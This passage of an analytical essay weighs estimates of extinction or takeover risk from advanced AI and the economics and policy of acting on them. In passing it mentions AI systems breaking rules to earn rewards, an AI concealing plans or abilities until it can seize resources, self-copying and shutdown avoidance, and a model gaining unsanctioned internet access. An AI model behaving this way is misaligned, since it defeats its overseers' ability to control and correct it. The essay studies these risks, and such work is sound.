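Every premise in the outer columns is within 15 percentage points of Carlsmith's, but their results differ tenfold. Two people could therefore find each other's views on every premise quite reasonable and still disagree tenfold about the conclusion. Carlsmith's own central estimate also varied, between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

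Events since then have made the first two premises look much more likely to be true. AI can now do some mathematics that the best humans couldn't, and companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four figures gives 9.9%. The third premise could have become more or less likely. Claude behaved well in its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, but other systems have broken rules to get what their developers rewarded.

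### Too many premises or too few

One complaint about this method is that a long chain of premises makes almost anything look unlikely, because people hesitate to call a premise 99% certain. If an argument has ten premises and someone cautiously gives each 90%, the result is 35%. With 99% for each, it would have been 90%.

People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise in Carlsmith's argument, AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage, despite the warnings that probably came first. A world where that has happened is probably worse at controlling AI than the world we know. Taking this into account might raise someone's estimate for the fifth premise from 40% to 60%, and the total from 5.1% to 7.7%. The catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false, for example if people built the systems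 out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this.

The opposite complaint is that a short chain of premises hides steps that could fail. The third and fourth premises, for example, rely on instrumental convergence, in the strong form that Thorstad finds unproven. Anyone who estimated the probability of the fourth premise without noticing that assumption might set it too high. Carlsmith acknowledges that a short chain can hide steps. He also has a general sense that visions of the future as specific as his are usually wrong.

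Splitting a premise into steps can raise or lower the result. If someone divides Carlsmith's fifth premise, which he puts at 40%, into three steps and gives each step 80%, the premise rises to 51%. If they give each step 60%, it falls to 22%. Carlsmith tried a version of his argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, but he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so this isn't much of a test. Estimates of the three premises from somebody who had never seen the six-premise version would be more informative.

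### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's 5% isn't a chance of extinction, because his argument ends with people permanently disempowered, and they might still be alive. To get from one to the other, you need a separate estimate of how often such an outcome would kill everyone. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research put the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of a takeover is 5%:

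- The chance of extinction through takeover is 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%.
- If takeovers kill half of all people on average, as Greenblatt also guesses, the chance that any particular person dies in one is 2.5%.
- If 95% of takeovers are existential catastrophes, which is Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 4.75%.

All of these describe the same view of the future, yet a headline could give the risk as 1.25% or nearly 5%. Working backwards, anyone who accepted Greenblatt's 25% and a 10% chance of extinction through takeover within a decade would have to put the chance of a takeover in that time at 40%. Someone who agreed with Hubinger about extinction but found 40% too high would have to put the chance that a takeover kills everyone above Greenblatt's 25%.

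The survey of AI researchers doesn't give separate estimates for extinction and severe disempowerment, because each of its three questions combined them. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, does distinguish between losing control and mass death, and is more confident about the first. Axios quotes him as expecting that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if they did.

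### What divides the estimators

In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether people disagree because they haven't listened to each other. In April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the tournament, they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

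It made little difference. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

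Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed more about what would follow:

- how soon AI would be far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

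The list doesn't include whether an AI would rather trade with people than take their resources, although the argument about resources depends on it. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The typical concerned participant chose 2045 as the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the typical sceptic chose 2450.

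The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. A reader commenting on the results added that the concerned group's summary began by saying that survival requires many things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities then lowers the chance of survival rather than the chance of extinction. If survival depends on six things that are each 90% likely, its chance is only 53%, whereas if extinction depends on six things that are each 60% likely, its chance is under 5%. Much of the disagreement may come from whether people think survival or extinction is the outcome that needs explaining.

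Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result by a very different method. They used language models to split statements about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, then compared optimists' arguments about existential risk with pessimists'. Where the arguments conflicted, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

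For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they predict different things. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually, with good AI systems keeping bad ones in check. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves until one fails in a way we can't recover from. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, two very different studies found that values aren't the main reason people disagree, which is fairly good evidence that better predictions could in principle narrow the gap.

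### What the numbers are worth

We have no series of superintelligences in which to count extinctions, so nobody can check an estimate of the risk the way they can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. As a substitute, *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses events that an AI takeover might resemble. These suggested that AI is far more likely to gain a large degree of control over the world than humans are to go extinct, but Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and full of subjective judgments.

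Another way to choose between the estimates is to trust the forecasters whose earlier predictions were most accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% somewhat less weight, but not to adopt the experts' 3%, since being right about test scores doesn't make someone right about extinction. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for AI research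 benchmarks were mostly accurate, but the same caution applies to their estimates of extinction risk.

These numbers don't measure risk the way an airliner's accident rate does. Axios points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Numbers are still more useful than words like "remote" or "serious", which two people can both accept while one means 0.1% and the other 20%. A number also lets others check whether someone's beliefs are consistent and see which premise that person would have to change. A difference between 0.1% and 20% is a real disagreement about how the world works, but the difference between 5% and 6% means almost nothing, because a change of wording or mood can move an estimate much further than that.

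Most of the questions that Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups identified will have answers in 2030. By then it should be clearer which group predicts AI better over a few years, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust that group's predictions about 2100.

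## When a small or disputed chance of extinction justifies action now

Governments have to choose a policy years before anyone will know whether 0.1% or 20% was the better estimate. The argument for acting early is that they can't wait to learn from a disaster, as people usually do. After a plane crash, investigators study the wreckage and engineers change the next plane. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and people who had permanently lost power might know exactly what went wrong but be unable to fix it. Bostrom has long argued that trial and error can't work for existential risks.

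A clear warning might also come too late. An AI that planned to seize resources would have a reason to hide the plan until it could succeed. Fast growth also looks harmless until shortly before it becomes dangerous. If energy use doubled every year, warming from waste heat would rise from about 0.8 °C to 12 °C in four years. Preparation is slow by comparison. Countries began signing the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

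But money spent early can go to the wrong things. Research in 1965 on keeping Good's ultraintelligent machine docile would probably have been of little use for today's systems, which work in ways hardly anyone expected then. Acting early makes most sense for work that takes a long time or would help with many kinds of AI, though this doesn't settle how much to spend on it.

### What people alive today would pay

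The argument holds even if we ignore the distant future. A 1% chance of extinction this decade gives everyone alive a 1% chance of dying from it. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Jones (2025), compares AI's existential risk with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population. Jones accepts that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Covid was also already killing people, which made it easier to agree that the danger was real.

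In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They choose the split that maximises

u(c) + (1 − p) × β × V

Here c is what they consume over the next ten years, u(c) is the satisfaction they get from it, p is the chance of extinction at the end of the decade, V is the value of the rest of their life, and β is a discount factor for the wait. Spending more on safety lowers both c and p. The effect on p follows this formula:

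p = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

p₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that money can remove. The number n is the total spending, measured in years of national income, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that the first year's worth eliminates. Jones's main case sets p₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at a half. Half of the danger is then beyond help, and each full year of national income halves the rest.

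Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, to 7.2% if spending a year's income would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9% if no amount of spending can remove more than a fifth of the total risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

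These shares look too high on the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years takes 1.58 years' income from each person, and lowers their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life they would have left at about 120 years of income, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 years' income to them. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The calculation treats ten years' income as one unit when it measures spending, but one year's income as one unit when it measures the value of life. Using ten-year units for both divides the benefit by ten:

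| Chance of extinction this decade if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending by Jones's calculation | Best yearly spending with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

When the units match, spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones's conclusion holds for someone who expects a 5% risk this decade, but not for someone who expects 1%, unless money reduces the risk more effectively than in the main case. Even by Jones's own calculation, people who trust the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade, would spend nothing.

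Smaller programmes are easier to justify if they work. Spending 0.1% of US GDP, or about $31 billion, every year for ten years costs each person a total of 1% of one year's income. If the rest of a life is worth 120 years' income, the programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 12,000, for example from 1% to 0.992%. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether any safety programme achieves it. The calculation counts only American lives, though lowering the risk would protect everyone else too.

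### If future generations count

Jones also models a modest concern for the future by adding one later generation as large as the present one. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises the best share in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5%. With matching units, the share rises from zero to about 2.7%.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* goes much further. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people could still be born. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, so even a tiny reduction would justify almost any expense.

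Thorstad mentions philosophers who hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist doesn't make the world better, and others who worry that our descendants might suffer. On the first view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people.

Counting future people also changes which disasters matter most. To someone alive today, a disaster that kills 99% of people is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody. But if the survivors could rebuild, extinction would be far worse for the future. Similarly, people might live comfortably under permanent disempowerment and mind it less than their descendants would.

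### When growth is worth the risk

The calculations so far assume that people will build advanced AI and estimate how much to spend on safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) is about whether to use it at all. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so another year of AI brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 6%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and people should stop using AI immediately.

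As people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra income less, so at some point they should stop even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income brings as much satisfaction as the last, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling brings half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

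A second version of the model has a single risk that people take when they switch the AI on. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, compared with never using the AI:

| Satisfaction from each doubling of income | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
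| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people can get only so much satisfaction from consumption. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a chance of extinction are "in the same units", since both change how likely people are to die.

Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. But if AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever, and Jones points out that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. If waiting 20 years made AI safer, most future people would still get the longer lives, so concern for them would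 favour waiting.

### Patients who wait

However, if advanced AI would halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, as in Jones's table, a year's delay would lead to about 40 million deaths that the AI could have prevented. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% can't justify a year's delay on these terms, but someone who puts it at 10% can if the year removes a twentieth of the risk. The comparison somewhat understates the case for delay, since extinction would also kill children, who have more years to lose than most patients. New drugs also need years of trials in any case, and companies could keep using narrower AI to search for them during a delay.

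Delay might also prolong the danger. Thompson describes a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster technological progress tends to lower the risk of extinction, or at least doesn't raise it, because methods for making technology safe arrive sooner. This applies to AI only if safety research speeds up as much as everything else. Pausing work on more capable systems while safety research continued would avoid the problem, though some of that research needs the more capable systems.

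### Pascal's mugging

An unarmed man stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. He promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give you a trillion extra days of happy life. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, so the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet. If you trust him less, he can promise more days to make up for it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and critics see the same trick in arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by the value of an enormous future.

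The objection works well against arguments that use the largest numbers. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a one in a trillion chance of extinction amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, and anyone can invent a scenario that merits a probability that small. The objection works much less well if we count only people alive today. At most eight billion lives are then at stake, and a one in a trillion chance of losing them all amounts to less than a hundredth of a death on average.

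A risk of several per cent isn't tiny. Few people would board a plane that had a 5% chance of crashing. But a 5% estimate of extinction risk comes from judgment, while a plane's risk can be estimated by counting past crashes. People who doubt the pessimists can still allow for the chance that they are right. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 20%, and that it is otherwise zero, should plan for a 2% risk.

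An uncertain estimate of the chance of extinction makes it harder to decide whether to act when a policy might increase the risk it is meant to reduce. For example, a country that stopped developing AI might leave the lead to a rival that took less care. Multiplying the chance of extinction by the size of the loss doesn't help, because the loss would be the same whether or not the country stopped.

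### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of extinction. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, and they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly however quickly the technology improves.

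They would make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. For example, they would deal with AI-written scam emails by improving email filters, because a model has no way to detect how the sender will use an email it writes. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because those companies would gain a great deal of power, a failure at one would affect everybody, and fewer outsiders could study the systems or build defences.

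This argument is strong for scams, hacking and other harms that society can recover from. It is weaker for a superintelligence, because resilience depends on having a chance to recover. Much therefore depends on their forecast that change will be slow. Even if AI advances quickly in mathematics, that doesn't show that factories, hospitals and armies will change at the same speed.

### Measures that need little agreement

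Narayanan and Kapoor favour monitoring how people use AI, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and many people who fear extinction want the same things. Incident reports help whether the next problem is a faulty medical chatbot or an AI that copies itself onto other computers. An emergency plan for running hospitals without a particular data centre would help after a storm or a cyberattack, and would also make it easier to switch off a dangerous AI running there. Measures like these can be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is zero.

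In the middle row of Jones's table, giving up advanced AI for good makes sense only if the risk is above 4.9%, or above 29% if AI would halve the death rate. A lower risk would justify a temporary halt, but companies and countries that stop alone may fall behind. Jones told Gilson that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company races because slowing down on its own wouldn't stop the others. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control. They want the United States to improve safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking such a race. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

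Governments could also prepare for a halt without ordering one, for example by keeping track of the largest data centres and agreeing in advance who may shut them down. This would make sense both to people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and to those who put it at 20%, though a government could misuse the power to shut down data centres.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

Most measures in 2026 were the kind that need little agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" as the administration does, to mean AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside assessments and supervision by independent boards. President Trump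 called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The first deadlines were set on 3 December. Each company must form an internal team to monitor its models and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that missing the date carries no penalty. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will also publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cyber and biological security, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

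These terms deal with nearer dangers, not with a superintelligence competing for the Earth's resources. A good auditor might still notice early signs of one, such as an AI that hides what it can do. The companies recognise the larger danger elsewhere. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus.

The US government also tests some models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with the Commerce Department, which evaluates the models' abilities and security, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Outsiders can't easily judge the government's wider system for reviewing advanced AI. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind it.

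OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The pause was a response to a security failure rather than a forecast of extinction, but the ability to contain and stop a system would matter for both. Because the pause lasted only 11 days, it is weak evidence of whether a company could sustain a year-long pause while its rivals continued.

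The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to addressing the danger of losing control to a superintelligence. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20's existing text on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity and economic growth. Burnham's call concerns disempowerment more directly than extinction, but people who kept control of AI could also stop it from taking the resources they need to live. As of early December, his proposal bound no other country.
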